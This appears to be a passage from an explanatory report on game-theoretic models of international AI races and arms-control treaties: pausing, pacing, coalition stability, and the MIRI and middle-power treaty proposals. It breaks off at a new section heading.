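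The host, however, has its own reason to fear entrapment, because it would bear some of the damage from an attack while the leader would collect most of the prize. The laggard might therefore get further by warning the host than by threatening the leader. If the leader values the host's support, the host could press the leader to accept a limit, as in the crisis that Fang, Johnson and Leeds describe. The warning would matter less to a host whose own security depended on the leader winning.

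Several rivals might also share an interest in stopping the leader. This makes sabotage more likely if each is willing to act, but less likely if each waits for another to take the risk. They could avoid such waiting by agreeing in advance who would respond to a violation and how, as in some proposed treaties that include sanctions. Such an agreement would also give the host a clearer warning, and give it earlier, while the leader's project could still be stopped without an attack.

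## When would both the leader and the laggard in an AI race choose to pause?

A race can endanger everyone in it, and fear of that danger might persuade both sides to stop without outside pressure. In the earlier examples, each racer lost a fixed 10 points. In other models, the loss depends on how much care the racers take, and the models differ on when the loss is large enough to stop them.

### Trading safety for speed

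Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

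A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Teams cannot leave the race, so the nearest thing to a joint pause is for all of them to choose complete safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when the teams are fully hostile and capability varies between 0 and 2. Capability can then count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

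| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each has less to lose by cutting safety. A team that cuts safety puts at risk the races it would have won anyway, which are half of all races with two equal teams but only a fifth with five.

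Information raises the danger because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes exactly as much care as its lead allows. A fully hostile leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

Adding teams sometimes reduces the risk. In a case where enmity is 0.5, capability varies between 0 and 6, and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Lowering enmity reduces the risk more reliably. Halving it for the two teams in the last column of the table cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

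### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, its makers might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could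 overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

For example, suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps these last two payoffs, which contradicts its argument, so the numbers here follow the text.) Each state then prefers to hold back if its rival does, because 10 is more than 2, and to race if its rival races, because 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. It is stable for both states to hold back or for both to race, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

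With these payoffs, the two states need little trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better once p exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need enormous data centres.

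Another example requires far more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build its own, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing carries only a 10% risk of an outcome that bad, so the United States races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Inspectors who could provide 50% confidence would be good enough in the first example but not in this one.

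The argument also depends on a state seeing little value in winning alone. If a government were confident it could control its own system, it might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then race even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

### The leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, work out when each of two unequal states would pause. The answer depends on four variables:

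- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control compares a catastrophe with a safe win. At a cost of 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technical uncertainty is the extent to which luck, and not the capability gap, decides who wins.

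Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause here resembles slow, fully careful development more than a halt. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

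A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus the winner's advantage if its rival wins safely, and the negative of the cost of losing control if there is a catastrophe. Four situations can result. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both pausing and both racing are stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

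The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and technical uncertainty is low (0.1). The last four columns show how bad a loss of control has to be for each situation to arise.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
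| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Subversion matters most for negotiations over a limit, because the leader is already willing to pause and the laggard is not. This example assumes a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, and counts a safe win as 100 points. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
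|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 88 / 12 | 51 / 21 |
| Leader races | 53 / −26 | 45 / −20 |

The leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader still wins 62% of the time, and those wins are safe. If both race, the leader wins 88% of the time, but every outcome carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard wins only 12% of the time if both pause, but 38% if it races against a paused leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

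The leader could threaten to race unless the laggard pauses. If the laggard believed the threat, it would pause, since 12 points are better than −20. But the threat is not credible, because the leader would get 45 points by carrying it out and 51 by pausing anyway. The leader's fear of catastrophe weakens its bargaining position.

The leader could still offer the laggard something in return for pausing. Roussel and colleagues do not consider such transfers, but their payoffs would allow them. Without a deal, the leader has 51 points and the laggard 21, for a total of 72. If both paused, the total would be 100, with 88 for the leader and 12 for the laggard. The laggard would need at least 9 more points to do as well as it would without a deal, and the leader could give up as many as 37 without doing worse. A transfer of 23 points, halfway between these limits, would leave the leader with 65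 and the laggard with 35. The laggard would also have to believe that the leader would keep making the transfers after the pause had begun, which raises the commitment problem again.

Restraint is easier between equally capable states when winning matters less. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling technical uncertainty has about the same effect, and also reduces the cost at which each state would pause regardless of the other from 8.9 to 2.2, because neither can count on winning by racing.

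Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The paper's evidence shows growing concern, but it does not measure how the US or Chinese government weighs a catastrophe against winning the race.

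The likelihood a government assigns to a catastrophe matters as much as its severity. Suppose two equally capable governments believed that racing carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and still brought the same gain in speed. By the same reasoning, they could sustain a joint pause only if losing control were about 38 times as bad as winning was good, instead of 1.6 times.

### Keeping pace with safety

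Developers in these models choose only once, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

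Firms "pace" when they advance only as fast as the threshold, which carries no risk. Whether they do depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as attractive as it is under the actual risk.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The effective hazard then has two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.

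The firms race when the hazard is below 0.5. If both go at full speed instead of half speed, each firm's profit grows faster by half of (2 − 1), or 0.5. A smaller hazard does not cancel this gain, so either firm would abandon joint pacing.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or pace. Both would prefer to pace together, but each would still race against a rival that never slowed down, because the progress it made by racing would raise its profit growth rate by half of 2, or 1, which is more than the hazard.

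The racing equilibrium disappears above 1. A leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did, because the safe interval would be worth more than the part of its lead it gave up.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is 0.1 ahead. Relative to its starting profit, the leader gets 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows until the laggard catches up and both then race. If both pace after the laggard catches up, the same formulas give about 0.370. The leader should therefore wait only if it expects the laggard to stop racing once the two are level.

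Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant disaster rate of 0.45, firms that could only race before would then have reason to pace, because racing gains a firm less when safety is moving almost as fast. More patient firms also find pacing easier to sustain when the hazard grows as they get further ahead of safety, because they care more about the dangerous later stages of a race.

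### Why the laggard keeps going while the leader waits

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up with the leader, and both firms pace only after that. This looks like Subversion but is much less dangerous, because the risk depends on the more advanced firm. The laggard therefore adds no risk by catching up, and it earns more as it improves.

The leader is less willing to wait if the laggard also slows down, because the gap between them then stays wide. The wider the gap, the more the leader gives up by letting its rival close it. With the numbers above, waiting is better for the leader than racing forever only if the laggard is less than about 0.3 behind.

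In this equilibrium, the leader accepts losing its lead in exchange for safety, so an agreement that froze both sides at once would be different. American negotiators might find that loss hard to accept. A leader far above the safety threshold might also refuse to wait, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability stays secret until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly raced for the whole lag would have a lead before its rival could respond, and would keep it even if the rival then raced too.

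With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. If the lag is 0.5 units of the model's time, cheating is worth about 0.395, so the firms can keep pacing. If the lag is 1, cheating is worth about 0.410, so a firm would do better to cheat. The lag matters only at intermediate risk, because at low risk the firms would not pace even if it were very short, and at high risk they could pace however long it was. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models could shorten the lag.

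In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. The results differ because the parties can use the information in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also reward a rival for holding back and punish it for speeding up.

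### What each side would get without restraint

An outside option means something different in each of these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have none because they cannot leave the race. In Katzke and Futerman's, the alternative to restraint is a race that both sides expect to go badly. In Subversion, the laggard's alternative is unusually good because it races while the leader pauses. It then gets 21 points, compared with −20 if both race.

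Fudenberg and Koh's version is closest to the outside option in bargaining theory. When the two firms are tied at the threshold, each can secure at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does. In their example, a joint race is worth 0.345 to each firm and joint pacing is worth 0.400. Restraint can last only while it is worth more to each firm than what that firm could secure by racing.

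| Model | What each side chooses | Its alternative to restraint | When both can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | Cut safety to win more often | Capability matters much more than risk-taking, or enmity is low |
| Katzke and Futerman | Hold back or race, once | A race that is bad for both | Each side trusts the other enough |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause or race, once | Race, perhaps against a paused rival | Losing control is costly enough to deter the laggard too |
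| Fudenberg and Koh | A speed, at every moment | Race from now on | Disaster risk is high enough and rivals notice cheating soon enough |

### Adding a third racer

The models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh include only two players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for more. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

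A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle.

| Labs | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

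A third lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab takes account of only a third of the danger its speed creates, instead of half, and it could win customers from two rivals instead of one. The exact percentages are illustrative, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the model so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario. Gan also assumes that the labs share a fixed amount of danger. If each new lab added its own danger, individual labs might slow down as more joined, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

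The effect of a third racer has to be inferred from the two-player results. Suppose that in Katzke and Futerman's first example, each state faces two rivals that decide independently, and one racing state is enough to make restraint fail for everyone. Each state would then need to think each rival at least 33% likely to hold back, up from 11% with one rival.

Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to narrow the conditions under which a pause would occur. Extending their contest formula to three equal states supports this. The cost at which a joint pause becomes stable rises from 1.6 to about 2.5, and the cost at which a state would pause even if all the others raced rises from 8.9 to about 12.

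In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of a third firm would depend largely on how it behaved. If it ignored safety and took the lead, the other two could not make themselves safe by slowing down. But if it responded to its rivals, pacing might become more attractive. If its progress cut each rival's profit as much as the second firm's progress does in the example, racing together would bring no extra growth in profit, so the three would have less to lose by pacing.

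### Giving the laggard an ally

An ally that strengthened the laggard could also encourage or discourage pausing. Suppose it cut the gap in Roussel and colleagues' model from 0.2 to 0.1. If losing control has a cost of 2, the leader would stop pausing and both would race, because the leader could no longer expect to win at a careful pace. If the cost is 3, the same alliance would make a joint pause possible. The laggard's chance of winning safely if both paused would rise from 12% to 27%, so it would have more to lose by racing.

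In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if an ally helped the laggard cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader would be willing to wait instead of racing. This assumes that the laggard will slow down once it catches up. If the alliance promised the laggard enough support to pull ahead, the leader would have less reason to let it catch up.

These inferences assume that the ally only adds capability. An ally might also demand a share of the prize or hide research, so that the leader would take longer to notice cheating. Either could undo the benefit of a smaller gap.

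### The case that racing is still rational

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe may not stop a race that has already begun. Tan considers two states racing to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy it gets most or all of the benefit, but both suffer equally if the AI goes wrong.

Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the second. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 500. Deploying it costs 10. The first state expects −30, since it gains 80 on average but loses 100 to the risk of catastrophe and 10 to deployment. The second expects −100 from the same risk. Both expect to lose, but going first is better by 70. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the first would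 expect −130 and the second −200, and the difference would still be 70. The size of the loss doesn't affect the difference because a state suffers it whether it goes first or second.

In this example, a state would rather go first than second whenever the system is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

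Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose each state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500 points. Each then sees an extra 50 points of benefit in going first, because it believes this would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Tan notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified racing on similar grounds.

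Tan's conclusion depends on comparing going first with going second. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan acknowledges a more hopeful result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, who studied states that have not yet begun to race. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side should assume that its rival will keep going. During a race, evidence that the rival would stop therefore matters more than further evidence that the technology is dangerous.

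The cancellation also requires the risk of catastrophe to be the same whichever state deploys first. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that a state which pauses and then wins causes no catastrophe. A state that races against a pausing rival therefore creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does discourage racing.

Tan suggests sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. In the example, neither state would gain by going first if the state that came second received at least 44% of the benefits. A leader might accept this while it still feared losing, but the laggard would need some assurance that the leader would share after winning.

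## How large a coalition holds together when outsiders gain from its restraint?

An agreement to limit AI can protect countries that never signed it. Economists call it *free riding* when a country benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Free riding is also a problem in climate talks, because a country that keeps burning coal still benefits when others stop. Most of the theory on this problem comes from the study of environmental treaties.

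In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a cartel would last, and economists later applied them to treaties. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (*internal stability*) and no outsider would gain by joining (*external stability*). In both tests, each party assumes that nobody else will join or leave in response to its decision.

### Why only three stay in

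In a model with ten identical parties, each decides how far to restrain its AI development. Restraint by any party benefits all ten equally. A party's payoff is the total restraint of all ten minus half the square of its own, so each extra unit of its own restraint is a greater burden than the last.

A party acting alone restrains itself by 1 unit, because going further would lower its own payoff. If all ten act alone, total restraint is 10 units, and each party gets 9.5 after subtracting what it gives up by restraining itself. Coalition members also count the benefit to one another, so in a coalition of k parties each restrains itself by k units. If all ten join, total restraint is 100 units and each party gets 50.

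| Coalition size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 | 31.5 |

All ten parties do far better together than alone, but each would do better still by leaving while the other nine stayed in the coalition. No coalition larger than three is stable. A coalition of three is stable because a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and an outsider that joined would drop from 15.5 to 14. A pair is also stable, but only just, because an outsider would get 11.5 whether it joined or not.

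The limit of three comes from comparing what a member saves by leaving with what it loses. A member that leaves a coalition of k cuts its own restraint from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. Total restraint falls by 2(k − 1), half of it because the leaver does less and half because each of the others now has one partner fewer to protect. The net gain from leaving is

(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2,

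which is positive whenever k is more than 3. Making restraint cheaper or more valuable for everyone changes the payoffs but not this limit.

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco found similarly small coalitions in 1993, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. In the example, the coalition is limited to three members even as the number of parties grows, so its share of the possible gain from cooperation falls from about 12% with ten parties to about 0.03% with 200.

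The number three is specific to this model. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and can be fewer than three or at least 200.

Several small coalitions can also coexist. If nine of the ten parties formed three groups of three, total restraint would rise to 28. Each member would get 23.5 and the outsider 27.5, and nobody would gain by leaving or switching groups. Geir Asheim and colleagues showed in 2006 that two agreements can leave everyone better off than a single global one. In AI, an American-led group and a Chinese-led group could each restrain their own members, although each would have to trust that the other was not using the time to get ahead.

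### Why real treaties are larger

Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental treaty has 25 members and that more than three-quarters of these treaties have more than five. One explanation is that large treaties often require little of their members. If the ten parties agreed to restrain by only 2 each, each would get 18 points, and a party that left while the others kept to the agreement would gain only half a point. A modest limit with many members can therefore do more good than a strict limit with three.

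*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers another explanation. In its model, countries can cut emissions by using less energy or by investing in green technology, and the treaty covers emissions but not investment. Countries invest little when new talks are near, because a country that already has clean technology will face pressure to make deeper cuts. If one country stays out, the others sign a short treaty and wait for it to come back. Investment then falls, which hurts the country that stayed out as well as the others.

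This threat can support a much larger coalition. Under their formulas, nine countries can hold together if next period's payoffs count for 90% as much as today's and the cost of investing rises 1.2 times as steeply as the cost of saving energy. An AI treaty could use the same threat only if its members were making long-term investments that also helped outsiders, such as safety research.

Parties may also stay because they expect one departure to cause others, a possibility Ray and Vohra analyzed in 2001. In the ten-party example, a coalition of four would lose a member, so a party that left a coalition of five would soon face a coalition of three. It would get 15.5 instead of 17.5, so all five stay. A coalition of eight also holds, because one departure would lead to others until five members remained, and the first party to leave would get 29.5 instead of 34. The two parties outside the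 coalition still free ride and get 65.5 each. This result assumes that parties can leave but never return.

In 1997, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed, more drastically, that if any party left, the others would stop cooperating. A party that left the full coalition would then get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so it would stay and take its 50. Larger groups would not gain by leaving either, since even nine parties leaving together would get only 41.5 each. The full agreement is therefore in the core.

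Ray and Vohra's objection to threats that hurt those who make them applies here too. The nine would each get 41.5 by carrying on without the tenth, but only 9.5 by giving up. Still, some treaties end automatically when too few parties remain. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the example of a plant protection agreement signed by 22 countries in South-East Asia and the Pacific. It also suggests that a harsher punishment might not have been credible in an agreement among 14 countries to control desert locusts.

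### Making it costly to stay out

William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with ambitious climate policies form a club and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. If each member in the example can impose a penalty that costs an outsider 1 point, a party that leaves a coalition of five gains 4 points from free riding and loses 4 to penalties, so five parties can hold together instead of three. If each member's penalty costs an outsider 3.5 points, all ten stay.

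Penalties on outsiders grow as the coalition does, which can draw in parties that would have ignored a smaller group. The penalties also have to be credible, but nine members that already get 41.5 each may prefer to keep selling chips to the tenth party. Tariffs are easier to sustain because they bring in revenue.

A benefit reserved for members works the same way. If membership gave each party access to something worth 31.5 points, none would leave the full coalition. But the coalition must be able to keep outsiders from getting the benefit, which is possible with access to a guarded data centre but not with a model that anyone can download.

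Members can also pay others to join. A fourth party would lose 1.5 points by joining a coalition of three, while the existing members would gain 2.5 each. They could each contribute half a point to cover the newcomer's loss and still gain 2. But each existing member would then have 13.5 points and could get 15.5 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments of this kind can enlarge a coalition only if some members commit to staying.

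Paying outsiders for restraint without asking them to join may be simpler. An outsider that raised its restraint from 1 to 3 would incur 4 points of extra cost and gain 2 points of extra benefit, so a payment of 2 would persuade it. Three members would together gain 6 points from the increase.

In *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, a preliminary paper, Miller and Watson (2025) show why a coalition may have to pay outsiders promptly. In their model, members meet repeatedly to renegotiate. Outsiders have no part in these talks, so members would drop any promise to reward or punish them later. The coalition can still pay an outsider soon after the outsider acts, because members can punish one another for failing to pay. In their example of a climate treaty, outsiders cut emissions by more than members do, but members end up better off.

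### Treaties that start only when enough parties join

Many environmental treaties take effect only once a set number of countries have joined. If the treaty in the example needed all ten parties, nobody could free ride on it. A party that refused to join would block the treaty and get 9.5 points, so it would rather join and get 50. If the treaty needed only eight, a coalition of eight would hold, and each member would get 34 points while each of the two outsiders would get 65.5.

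The lower threshold gives a lower average payoff. A party that did not know whether it would end up inside or outside could expect 40.3 points with a threshold of eight and 50 with a threshold of ten. But a threshold of ten lets any one party block the treaty. Real parties have different interests, so a country that expected to profit from a race could refuse to sign even if the other nine badly wanted a limit. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* has countries choose the threshold before they decide whether to join, and finds that a coalition of only some countries can result.

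Even with a threshold, nobody has a reason to sign first if everyone expects the treaty to fail. And if nine of the ten required parties have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would do better to change the rules and go ahead than to abandon the treaty. If the tenth party expects them to do this, it can still free ride.

### When an outsider can win

In the environmental model, an outsider benefits from others' restraint but cannot use its freedom to defeat them. With AI, it might be able to. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best system will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage will keep growing until nobody can resist it. If so, an outsider that reached this point while others held back would eventually be able to defeat them, as well as benefiting from their restraint.

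This changes the usual argument for keeping promises. Suppose the ten parties face the same choice every year and all restrain themselves fully, earning 50 points each per year. A party that secretly returned to minimal restraint would get 90.5 in the first year. If the others then abandoned the agreement, it would get 9.5 in every later year. A party gains nothing by cheating if it values each year at least half as much as the one before.

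If cheating also brings a one-in-four chance of winning a permanent lead worth 200 points a year, the cheat can expect about 57 points a year after the first year, compared with 50 from cooperating. It will then cheat however much it cares about the future, because the others may never get a chance to punish it.

The danger of losing can also help hold the coalition together. When the tenth party leaves in the original example, the other nine continue because they prefer 41.5 to 9.5. If the leaver's progress threatened each of them with a loss of more than 32 points, they would rather resume their own AI development. The tenth party could foresee this and would have less reason to leave. Fear of being overtaken makes Chander and Tulkens's threat credible, provided the nine notice the departure and catch up before the leaver has won.

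AI agreements have another advantage over climate agreements because few countries can currently build the most advanced systems. A coalition of two or three countries could include almost everyone who might win an AI race, but could not do much about the world's emissions. Barnett thinks a limit could start with an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. Such a limit would be harder to arrange if AI development spread to more countries or if more states stopped aligning with either power.

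### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025, begins with the two leading powers, the United States and China. The accompanying paper estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years, so the treaty has to deal with countries that refuse to join.

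It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many. Runs above a hundredth of the limit would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Even at full theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the limit.

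The coalition would refuse to supply AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out. Countries that joined could use AI hardware under supervision and might receive security guarantees. If these inducements failed, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotage by cyberattack or the destruction of hardware, against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

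These measures combine penalties with reserved benefits, and the chip supply chain makes the penalties unusually strong. MIRI points out that outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and they would struggle to replace them because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Import bans on outsiders' AI services would protect companies inside the coalition from competitors that spent less on safety.

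MIRI also acknowledges that outsiders could weaken the treaty without building superintelligence. Monitoring them costs money, which may discourage small countries from joining while the coalition is still small. Companies could move research abroad, and a few expert researchers could greatly strengthen an outsider's programme. MIRI proposes that wealthier members share the costs and that the treaty forbid people and companies in member countries to assist banned research anywhere. Research into algorithms is harder to contain, and MIRI accepts that enough progress by outsiders could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips.

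MIRI's exit procedure is designed to make leaving unattractive. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Finke's four-month notice period was meant to do the opposite. MIRI's procedure makes it harder to leave and race, but it also gives a reason not to sign to any state that fears it may need to leave.

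The hardest question is who would enforce the exit terms against the United States or China. Either could block a challenge inspection of its own facilities, because every such inspection would require consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, where both would have a veto. Both would run intelligence operations to check compliance, and any member could take Protective Actions without a vote. Enforcement against one founder would therefore depend mostly on the other's willingness to risk a conflict. The researchers concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's AI clusters.

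A superpower might see no reason to give up its lead and give rivals the means to hold it to that decision. The treaty makes sense only to leaders who already think a race would probably end badly for everyone, and the researchers admit that the political will for it does not exist. If the leaders of both superpowers came to think this, they would find it easier to agree than ten parties would, and their control over chips would give them a way to bring in other countries. The treaty's inducements and penalties work better on those countries than on the two superpowers, whose cooperation matters most.

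### A treaty led by middle powers

A proposal associated with the campaign group ControlAI and the London AI company Conjecture assumes that neither superpower will agree at first. Middle powers would sign their own treaty and use it to press the superpowers into an arrangement for checking that nobody was building superintelligence. MIRI's rules on training, chips and research could serve as that arrangement.

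The treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population, so early signatories would not have to confront a superpower while the group was too small to have any influence. The population requirement is probably harder to meet. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion, and the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million people. The group would need India, which has joined Pax Silica, or several other populous countries.

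Once the treaty was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A country that pursued more dangerous research would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and impose them together, so that no member faced a superpower's retaliation alone.

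A requirement for all ten signatures prevents free riding, but the threshold can leave up to 80% of the world economy outside when the treaty starts, so the penalties have to bring in the rest. Suppose a superpower expects racing to bring it 30 points more than joining, and each member's sanctions would reduce that advantage by 2. Fifteen members could persuade it to join. If superintelligence came closer and the advantage of racing rose to 100 points, it would take fifty.

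The proposal's supporters accept that timing is crucial, because a superpower that believed it was about to win might put up with even complete isolation for a while. They hope to act before that point and expect the pressure to grow as more countries join. If one superpower joined, the other would face both its main rival and the rest of the coalition.

### Could the superpowers buy off the members?

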